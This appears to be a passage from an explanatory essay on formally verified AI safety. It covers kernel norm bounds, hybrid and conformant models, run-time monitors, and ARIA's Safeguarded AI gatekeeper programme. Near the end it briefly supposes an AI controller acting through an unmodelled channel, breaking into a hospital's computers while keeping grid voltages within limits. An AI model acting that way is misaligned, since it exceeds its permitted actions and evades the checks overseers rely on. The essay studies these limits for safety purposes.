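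Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, explain that a finite set of exact measurements gives only a lower limit on the norm. One can always add a narrow bump to the function that is zero at every measured speed, which leaves the data unchanged and makes the norm as large as one likes. Their method measures how fast the norm of the fitted curve levels off as points are added, and extrapolates. It needs noise-free measurements and a function smoother than the kernel requires, so it replaces the unknown norm with an assumption about smoothness. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead assumes that the true norm behaves like another random draw from a set of norms that the algorithm generates.

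Fiedler and colleagues showed the effects of a bad guess by testing SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for a machine's best setting while trying to avoid unsafe ones, on a function whose norm they knew. Each row of the table covers 10,000 runs. The guarantee would allow about 100 failures in each of the first two rows.

| How the width of the band was chosen | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
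|---|---|
| Bound with the true norm | 0 |
| Bound with an assumed norm of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 |
| Rule of thumb, β = 2 | 2,862 |

Setting B extremely high to be safe doesn't work either, because the band becomes so wide that the algorithm can't move from its starting point. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a realistic B from what engineers typically know about a machine. They propose using limits on the function's slope and on the noise instead. Engineers can at least interpret the slope limit, as the most that braking can change when the speed rises by a given amount. But the slope limit is still an assumption, and dry friction violates this assumption too.

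*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that nobody can certify a policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Generic models therefore need assumptions about form, as equations do, and theirs are harder to check. An engineer who doubts that friction is proportional to speed can take the pivot apart or run it at another speed, but no comparable inspection yields a norm for a generic model. Mechanistic models are easier to certify for this reason, although the viscous equation shows that this advantage is lost if nobody checks the assumption.

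### Twenty-six minutes or two days

The generic assumption is also weaker, so it takes more data to reach the same accuracy. The full pendulum, with angle, speed and torque as inputs, allows a controlled comparison by calculation. After N samples, the average squared error of a fitted model is about

D × noise variance / N

where D is the number of coefficients that the data effectively have to determine. For the equation D is 3. For a Gaussian process D depends on the kernel and grows slowly with N.

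Suppose the squared-exponential kernel is set for accelerations of about 10 radians per second squared that vary over distances twice the typical size of each input, and that the inputs are independent and normally distributed. The Gaussian process then needs about 21 million samples, or 58 hours of data, to match the average error the equation reaches after 26 minutes, with D at about 400. Doubling those distances, which assumes a smoother function, cuts this to about 5 million samples, or 14 hours. Both are far less than the 600 days needed for the table of 50,000 rows, because the Gaussian process shares information between neighbouring states.

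The Gaussian process loses that advantage over the table when the engineer needs a certified bound. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the equation's error bound is 4 standard deviations wide on each side. For the Gaussian process with 21 million samples, β is 49 plus B. The engineer would need nearly 8 billion samples to bring its certified error at a typical state down to 0.025 radians per second squared, the accuracy required of the equation and the table. Collecting them would take about two and a half years of swinging, which is longer than the table needs. The formula is conservative, and a sharper theorem might reduce that figure considerably, but the engineer would still need a value for B.

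## Can a learned correction be added without losing the guarantee?

The Gaussian process fitted to the pivot's braking was already part of a hybrid model, because gravity and the motor's torque stayed in the equation and only the friction came from data. In general, a hybrid model has the form

next state = F(state, input; θ) + r(state, input) + noise

where F is the mechanistic prediction, θ its parameters and r the *residual*, the difference between the real dynamics and the equations. Any guarantee depends on what the verifier knows about r. An engineer can set a limit on its size, learn it from data together with a confidence band, or give it a probability distribution and estimate it jointly with θ.

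### A fixed limit on the residual

Let Rₖ be the reachable set after k steps, and let W contain every combination of residual and noise that the limit allows in one step. For each θ in the confidence set, the verifier computes

Rₖ₊₁ = F(Rₖ) ⊕ W

where ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. The residual may take a different value at each step, so every step adds another copy of W, which the dynamics then carry forward.

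For the pendulum with dry friction f = 0.3, the viscous equation fitted to speeds up to 0.4 radians per second had a coefficient of 1.325 instead of 0.2. Its residual acceleration at a positive speed v is f(3.75v − 1). This never exceeds f in size in the recorded swings, but at 4 radians per second it is 14f, or 4.2 radians per second squared. Taking the largest recorded residual as the limit therefore raises the predicted peak of the 4-radian-per-second swing only from 56 to 58 degrees, and the verifier still certifies a pendulum that actually passes 72 degrees.

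Suppose the engineer takes the pivot apart, tests the bearing, and finds that dry friction is at most 0.35 at any speed and that all other friction is viscous. The slow swings still fix b + 3.75f at 1.325. At 4 radians per second, the residual can then be anything from zero to 14 × 0.35 = 4.9.

| What limits the residual | Highest peak the verifier must allow |
|---|---|
| No residual allowed | 56° |
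| Largest value in the slow swings (0.3) | 58° |
| Bearing test, with a limit that grows with speed | 76° |
| Only that friction never pushes the pendulum along | 79° |
| Bearing test, with one limit of 4.9 for all speeds | 89° |

The single limit of 4.9 is sound but worse than assuming no friction, because it allows the residual to push the pendulum upwards even when it has almost stopped. With the limit that grows with speed, the predicted peak widens from a single value of 56 degrees to a range of 56 to 76 degrees, which includes the real peak. The verifier now rejects the swing. It can approve passes through the bottom at up to 3.25 radians per second, compared with a true limit of 3.39 and a limit of 3.13 without any knowledge of friction.

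### A learned residual with its own band

A learned residual gives an estimated correction μ(x) at each state x and the half-width ρ(x) of an error band around it. The verifier adds μ(x) to the mechanistic prediction and allows for any further error up to ρ(x). Since the reachable set contains many states, the verifier usually has to use the largest ρ in the set. If the band holds at all states at once with 95 per cent probability, the verifier counts the 5 per cent risk once, however many steps the run has.

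*Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses such a band to bound how far a drone strays from its planned path. Let e be the tracking error and V(e) an energy-like function that is zero only when e is zero. The controller reduces V at a rate of at least c₁|e|², and the unlearned part of the residual can raise it at a rate of at most c₂ρ|e|. V therefore falls whenever |e| exceeds c₂ρ/c₁, a threshold that halves if the band is halved. *Neural Barriers* (2026) puts a confidence region around a neural network's residual for a similar reason, and notes that errors in predicting the residual may lead to safety violations.

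These arguments hold only if the band is valid wherever the system goes. Suppose the engineer fits a Gaussian process to the residual of the viscous equation and again assumes a norm of at most 2, which implies a residual of at most 2. The verifier would certify a pass at 3.5 radians per second, but the real pendulum would reach 62 degrees, because the residual at that speed is 3.6. Outside its data, a badly fitted equation can leave more to correct than no equation would. The same norm limit did not cause this error when the Gaussian process learned all of the braking, because the braking is only about 1 at these speeds.

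Learned residuals work on real aircraft. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) flew a quadrotor in a figure of eight with a 60-gram payload, with clipped propeller tips, and with both. In each case the learned residual compensated for the change within one iteration, and the planner could then fly the damaged drone closer to its new limits. This is good evidence of fast adaptation, but a guarantee would also have to cover the flight before the correction has been learned.

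### When the correction and the parameters compete

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, introduced the best-known statistical version of a hybrid. Each measurement is modelled as

measurement = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

where x stands for the experimental conditions and the *discrepancy* δ is a Gaussian process with mean zero. Bayesian updating then gives a joint distribution over θ and δ. To compute a reachable set, a verifier could take a region of pairs (θ, δ) with 95 per cent of the probability and follow each pair through the whole run. In practice one would draw sample pairs and simulate them, which estimates a risk without proving a bound. As with other Bayesian methods, the 95 per cent need not match the region's coverage.

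The difficulty is that θ and δ can explain the same data. For any value of θ, there is a δ that makes the sum match reality exactly: reality minus the simulator's output. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed the consequences in 2014 with a "simple machine" that turns effort x into work. The simulator is the straight line θx. The real machine loses some effort to friction and delivers

0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

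so the true θ, its efficiency at very low effort, is 0.65. O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, reports that fitting the line alone to efforts between 0.1 and 4 gives 0.562 with 11 measurements and 0.571 with 91. The standard deviation falls from 0.029 to 0.012, so more data make the wrong answer look more certain. Efforts between 2 and 6 give 0.528. Adding δ widens the distribution and stops it from becoming falsely precise, but it still misses 0.65.

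Li and Xiong (2022) compare several remedies in *Physical Parameter Calibration*. The estimates below are averages for 61 measurements, at efforts from 0.2 to 4 in their own method.

| Treatment of the discrepancy | Estimate of θ (true value 0.65) |
|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan's original prior | 0.533 |
| The same, with prior knowledge of the discrepancy's shape | 0.638 |
| Li and Xiong, discrepancy averaging zero over all efforts | 0.574 |
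| Li and Xiong, discrepancy averaging zero below an effort of 1 | 0.629 |
| Li and Xiong, with the true average supplied | 0.650 |

The shape information specified, for example, that δ and its slope are zero at zero effort and that δ then decreases. Li and Xiong's method improves a little on the original prior even with its default assumption that the discrepancy averages zero, but the three estimates closest to 0.65 all rely on extra information about the discrepancy. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends a discrepancy term when the residuals show a smooth pattern and says it helps prevent biased parameters, but the simple machine shows that the term alone may not be enough to prevent that bias.

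This ambiguity does not affect predictions within the range of the data, because they depend only on the sum of simulator and discrepancy. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) proves that such predictions converge on the truth under certain conditions, even though the parameter estimates can be unreasonable. Far outside the data, δ returns to its mean of zero, so the prediction comes from the simulator alone. At an effort of 6, the real machine delivers 3.0 units of work. The line with the best-fitting slope of 0.565 predicts 3.4, and the line with the true slope predicts 3.9, so even a perfect estimate of θ would not have made the extrapolation accurate.

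The pendulum's slow swings are ambiguous in the same way. They fit a viscous coefficient of 0.2 with a discrepancy δ of 0.3, or a coefficient of 1.325 with a smaller δ. Once δ has faded to zero, the first fit predicts braking of 0.8 at 4 radians per second, and the second predicts 5.3.

### Enlarging a model until it contains the records

*Reachset conformance* doesn't require knowing what caused the residual. A model is reachset-conformant if, at every step, its reachable set contains every output the real system could produce. So if the model can't reach 60 degrees, the system can't either. According to *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025), Althoff and Dolan introduced the idea in 2012. Recorded data can establish conformance only for the recorded runs, so practical methods enlarge a model until its reachable sets contain those runs, then bound the probability that a new run falls outside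 them.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, do this as follows:

1. Take a fitted or textbook model and keep its equations fixed.
2. Add uncertainty of unknown width in chosen places. Their pendulum has five widths, for the starting angle, the starting speed, the torque, a disturbance and the sensor noise.
3. Linearise the model around each planned run, so that the reachable set grows in proportion to the widths.
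4. Use a linear program to find the widths that give the smallest reachable sets containing every measurement.
5. Add a further allowance for the error of the linearisation.

If the method fits d widths to n independent runs, the chance that a new run is covered is on average at least

1 − d/(n + 1)

For the pendulum, 500 runs give at least 95 per cent coverage with confidence above 99.9999 per cent, and 98 per cent coverage takes about 1,160 runs. As with parameters, the amount of data needed depends on the number of widths, not the number of states, but here the equations can be wrong. In the simulations, the real pendulum was 5 per cent longer than the modelled one, and models built from 200 runs covered about 99 per cent of new runs. Coverage was about 98 per cent on measurements from an industrial robot.

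Reachable sets that contain every measurement separately are enough to check a limit on the angle, but not a property that depends on the order of events. Suppose a single kick moves a resting pendulum to +a or −a, where it stays for the next reading. The reachable set is {+a, −a} at both readings, so these sets also allow a jump from one side to the other. *Trace conformance* requires the model to reproduce each record as a whole. In the pendulum tests, models fitted for trace conformance reproduced about 98 per cent of the new records in full, while those fitted only for reachset conformance reproduced none. Their reachable sets were nearly the same size.

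The formula assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Lützow and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold under changed operating conditions, so a guarantee based on recordings of slow swings would still not cover a swing at 4 radians per second. Dry friction is also a problem because the method needs smooth equations. Even a smoothed friction term in the robot model was so steep near zero speed that the bounds on the linearisation error sometimes grew without limit.

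*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) applied reachset conformance to a car brake on a test bench. Six widths were fitted to six braking runs, including runs with wet and corroded discs, and the resulting model also enclosed two runs not used in the fitting. However, the formula guarantees only 1 − 6/7, or 14 per cent, and the paper acknowledges that a useful guarantee would need many more runs. When engineers doubled the gain of the pressure controller, pressure rose faster, and the old model did not enclose part of the rise between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. One new run was enough to enlarge the model to contain the change, but not to give a strong guarantee for the new controller. The study also replaced the physical equations for the hydraulic unit with a small neural network.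 This version could also be made conformant, but its reachable sets were wider, so a verifier would approve less.

### Watching the model while the system runs

A *run-time monitor* compares each new measurement with what the verified model allows. One such tool, ModelPlex, derives this check from the model and proves the check correct. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that ModelPlex tests whether the model could have produced the observed change from one state to the next. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) contrasts ModelPlex with Simplex, an older scheme that checks only whether the controller's decisions are safe. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses monitoring to extend proofs about a simple abstract model to open-source driving software,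 and tests the combination in simulation.

With noisy measurements, the check becomes a statistical test of whether to reject the model. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that monitoring a single learned model is uninformative, because the model is almost certainly slightly wrong and an alarm would be justified from the start. It makes more sense to monitor a set of models, such as those described by an equation with a bounded residual, and to raise the alarm when none of them fits the data.

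The delay depends on the size of the error. If the residual exceeds its limit by a constant amount e, and each measurement has noise σ, the average excess reaches five standard errors after about

25σ²/e² measurements

The pendulum is measured 100 times a second, with noise of 1 radian per second squared. At 4 radians per second, the fitted equation is wrong by 4.2, so a monitor that allows no residual would detect the error within about three measurements, or 0.03 seconds. An error of 0.3 would take 2.8 seconds to detect, but the upswing lasts only half a second. Any error below about 0.75 would go undetected until the pendulum had peaked and could raise the peak by three or four degrees, so the verifier has to leave that much margin.

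An early alarm also needs an effective response. Suppose the pendulum weighs 1 kilogram and its motor applies its full 2 newton metres against the motion as soon as the alarm sounds. After a pass at 4 radians per second, the pendulum still reaches between 61 and 62 degrees, so even detection within 0.03 seconds is too late. At 3.6 radians per second, the same response keeps it below 60 degrees even if the pivot has no friction. A verifier can prove this without the suspect friction equation, so it is a sound basis for a fallback, provided the alarm again sounds within 0.03 seconds.

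*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) accordingly asks engineers to specify a required response and a deadline for every condition they monitor. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that the fallback is less useful if it can fail for the same reason as the main system. If the pendulum's only speed sensor reads too low, the monitor may miss the problem, and a fallback using the same sensor may brake too late. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, therefore recommends testing the safeguards both individually and together.

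## How far does the strategy reach beyond well-understood physical systems?

Engineers have long trusted the laws that describe pendulums, drones and car brakes, and a hybrid model can allow for modest errors in those laws. But a guarantee about a more general AI system may also have to cover the behaviour of patients, markets and voters. Most domains include some behaviour that trusted equations describe and some that they don't, in proportions that vary widely from one domain to another.

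### Grids, epidemics and economies

Electrical grids are among the best-understood cases. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) trains controllers for home devices using an alternating-current model of a local three-phase network. In a standard model of this kind, each section of line has a symmetric 3-by-3 matrix of complex impedances, which takes 12 real numbers. A network of 100 sections therefore has up to 1,200 constants, ignoring capacitance. The number of constants grows with the network, unlike the pendulum's three, but engineers can calculate most of them from the type and length of each cable.

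The equipment people connect to a power grid is harder to model than the cables. On 10 August 1996, growing power swings blacked out about 7.5 million customers in western North America. When Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) simulated the same events with the standard model of that grid, the swings died away. To reproduce the blackout, they had to correct the models of loads and generator controls, among other things. Similarly, a vehicle model can reliably predict braking but not the behaviour of other road users.

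Models of epidemics and drug dosing track people or molecules as they move between compartments. The models keep count of them correctly, but the rates of movement summarise biology and behaviour that nobody can derive from physics. The dengue model that Kao and Eisenberg fitted had only six unknown parameters, and data from a whole epidemic could not determine them. Forecasts of COVID-19 cases in the United States were also unreliable while waves were growing. Drug dosing is easier because a doctor can measure the concentration in a patient's blood and adjust the next dose.

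Economies have accounting identities but few trusted laws of behaviour. A standard model of the US economy by Smets and Wouters (2007) has 36 estimated parameters. Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) found that it forecast inflation and growth very poorly, although statistical models and expert judgement did equally badly. They add that the economy was so stable in those years that there was little to predict. A deeper problem, which the economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976, is that people adapt to policy, so parameters fitted under one policy can change under the next. A controller that manages an economy could therefore invalidate the model used to certify it.

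### Unmeasured states, missing laws and open channels

A model needs a description of the present to predict the future, and critics of guaranteed safety doubt that anyone can measure the present well enough. In 2024, scientists at Google and elsewhere published a 1.4-petabyte map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even with a perfect model of physics, nobody could tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from observations and allow generously for uncertainty. In his programme thesis, Dalrymple calls for guarantees that hold over an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, so exact measurements aren't needed.

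The strategy works when small initial differences stay small, as they do for a gently swinging pendulum. In a chaotic system whose errors double every two days, making measurements ten times as precise extends a forecast by less than a week. Dalrymple therefore wanted early applications to be "predictable in principle", which rules out chaotic systems except over short periods.

A different objection applies to biology, where compact laws may not exist or may be far out of reach. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that would screen DNA orders and verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. Critics reply that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple bacterial cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software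 engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the required knowledge to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

The objection is strong against a full simulation but weaker against a cautious bound. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification demands. A synthesiser that makes only sequences on an approved list needs almost no model of the body, though someone would still have to decide what belongs on the list. It would also refuse every harmless new sequence, whereas the specification Dalrymple and colleagues give requires it to accept useful ones.

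Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI is dangerous, good enough world models must be possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough to model. This doesn't show that a model good enough for verification is possible, because an attacker can succeed with one workable plan, corrected along the way, whereas a verifier has to bound the effects of every action the system might take. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

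An AI might also act outside the conditions its model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues would make staying inside those conditions part of the specification. The proof can then proceed step by step. If the model is right inside a region and implies that the next state is also inside it, a system that starts there never leaves. For the pendulum, this would mean proving that the speed never exceeds the tested range.

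The argument fails if the model omits a channel through which the AI can act. A grid controller with internet access could break into a hospital's computers while keeping every voltage within limits, and a model of only the grid's voltages would not cover the break-in. It would also be hard to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server, since the proof would need a model of that server. The approach can be defended more narrowly, because engineers choose what they build and can give the controller no output except a charging current, then verify the hardware that enforces this limit. This protects against the controller, but not against another AI that somebody else has left unrestricted.

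### Leaving people's choices open

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself be a general intelligence. They suggest using *nondeterminism* instead. The world model gives a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of which may be random, and the verifier must prove that the specification holds for all of them. The strength of the guarantee then depends on how well the system can counter the worst behaviour in the set.

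Suppose 30 homes with electric cars on one street share a cable. The supply is 230 volts, the cable's resistance is 0.05 ohms, each charger draws 32 amperes, and the voltage at the far end must not fall below 216. If all the chargers are at the far end and nothing else is switched on, n of them lower the voltage by 0.05 × 32 × n, or 1.6n volts. The voltage can safely drop by 14 volts, so at most eight chargers can run at once.

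| Assumption about the 30 owners | What the verifier can prove |
|---|---|
| Each charges 10 per cent of the time, independently | The voltage is too low 0.2 per cent of the time |
| Each charges at most 20 per cent of the time, independently | The voltage is too low at most 13 per cent of the time |
| They may do anything | The voltage never falls below 182 |
| They may do anything, but the chargers share at most 280 amperes | The voltage never falls below 216 |

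A cheap night tariff could make everybody plug in at midnight, which would make both percentages wrong. The shared limit of 280 amperes gives a full guarantee without predicting anyone's behaviour, but it slows charging. With all 30 cars plugged in, each gets about 9 amperes instead of 32.

A health authority has no such limit on infections. Suppose each case lasts five days and infects between 0.8 and 1.3 other people, depending on how much people choose to mix. In a simple model of exponential growth, the number of cases will be between 0.57 and 2.3 times today's after two weeks, and between 0.09 and 37 times after 60 days. If demand for beds follows the number of cases, a verifier can certify that a hospital won't run out within two weeks only if the hospital is less than 43 per cent full today. To certify the same for 60 days, it would have to be less than 3 per cent full. Such guarantees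 are useful over short periods, provided somebody renews them with fresh data.

For a chatbot, it may be impossible to guarantee safety. If a nondeterministic model allows readers to respond to a message in any way, every message has some possible response that leads to harm. Dalrymple's thesis proposes counting only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. This excludes harm the AI didn't cause, but the worst case can still include a reader who becomes violent only after seeing the message. Ruling out that reader requires a theory of how people respond to messages, which nondeterminism was supposed to make unnecessary.

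### What ARIA proposed and what it now funds

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple's original 2024 thesis for the programme proposed a *gatekeeper*. AI would help experts write an auditable world model and a specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. A backup controller would take over whenever verification failed. By its end, the programme was to demonstrate a system that outperformed existing operations in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing a power grid or running clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade countries to cooperate on using advanced AI only with such safeguards.

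The selection criteria excluded much of biology and society. A suitable domain had to be difficult mainly because it had many interacting parts, not because it lacked scientific consensus or adequate measurements. Yet Dalrymple's list of areas to explore included epidemics, climate and research planning, which only partly meet that condition. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams for a first phase of applications and planned £8.4 million for a second.

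ARIA then cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, which had a budget of £18 million according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in a revised thesis in May 2026. The £18 million pays for tooling, the languages, software and interfaces that people and AI agents use to write and check models, specifications and proofs. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for that work.

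Cybersecurity suits proofs unusually well because a program's behaviour follows from its code and the hardware that runs it, which leaves few unknown constants to estimate. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme, as a precedent. Its verified software, including the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports verified software but denies that it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Success in cybersecurity would also be little evidence about mechanistic models of physical systems, because proofs about software don't depend on whether fitted equations are right.

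Ammann still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. For scientific models of epidemics, climate or economies, certified autonomy is no longer the goal, and Ammann suggests that verification may have to establish consistency instead of correctness.

Both theses call for one mathematical framework that handles probabilities and sets of possibilities together, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose a robot steps left or right at random with equal probability, a person chooses which way to step, and they collide if they pick the same side. If the person must choose first, the worst-case probability of a collision is 1/2. If the person can watch the robot and then choose, it is 1. A framework therefore has to record what each unknown choice can depend on. For a human or AI adversary who watches the system, only the higher probability is safe to use.

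Published results from the physical applications are still modest. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, for which central control would need too much computation and communication. One of its two listed outputs, GradMAP by Zhou and colleagues, trains a separate neural network to control each device using local measurements and no communication. During training, a power-flow model calculates how the devices' combined actions affect the electricity network, so the method can penalise violations of the network's limits. This is a good use of trusted equations, but penalties in training don't prove that a controller will respect the limits in every situation. The other output uses reinforcement learning to adjust the power that AI data centres draw, to help stabilise the grid's frequency. PSAL Oxford lists connecting its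 platform to the gatekeeper as an objective, but neither output's description mentions a safety certificate. A University of York project received £460,000 to study in simulation how general-purpose AI models could be used safely in automated driving.

### When proofs and models become cheap

Ammann expects AI agents to produce proofs far faster than people can, while a small trusted program checks them. That speed would make it practical to divide a confidence set into many more boxes, repeat a proof for dozens of rival models, or redo it after every design change. AI could also connect models that people now build separately. In one of Dalrymple's examples, a lockdown in an epidemic model changes the demand for electricity in a grid model. Such connections could matter a great deal, because Helios and Falcon 1 failed through interactions between parts.

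A proof checker would still accept the false certificate for the pendulum whose dry friction the engineer left out. So would a consistency check, because the viscous equation is consistent with mechanics.

Models that are easy to produce can add to the risk, because people have to audit more assumptions. Suppose an AI writes a world model with 1,000 independent assumptions, and each has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious error that the auditors miss. The chance that at least one such error remains is 63 per cent. Ammann recognises that trust comes to depend on specifications and assumptions. The programme funds tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and it plans run-time monitors. Ammann also lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system actually in use. For example, the buyer of a DNA synthesiser can check every line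 of its proof and still not know whether the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof.

AI can help design and interpret experiments, but it can't always speed up the system under study. Sampling a pendulum 100 times a second gives 240 readings in 2.4 seconds, but measuring an economy every quarter takes 60 years to give as many, and people's behaviour may change several times in that period.
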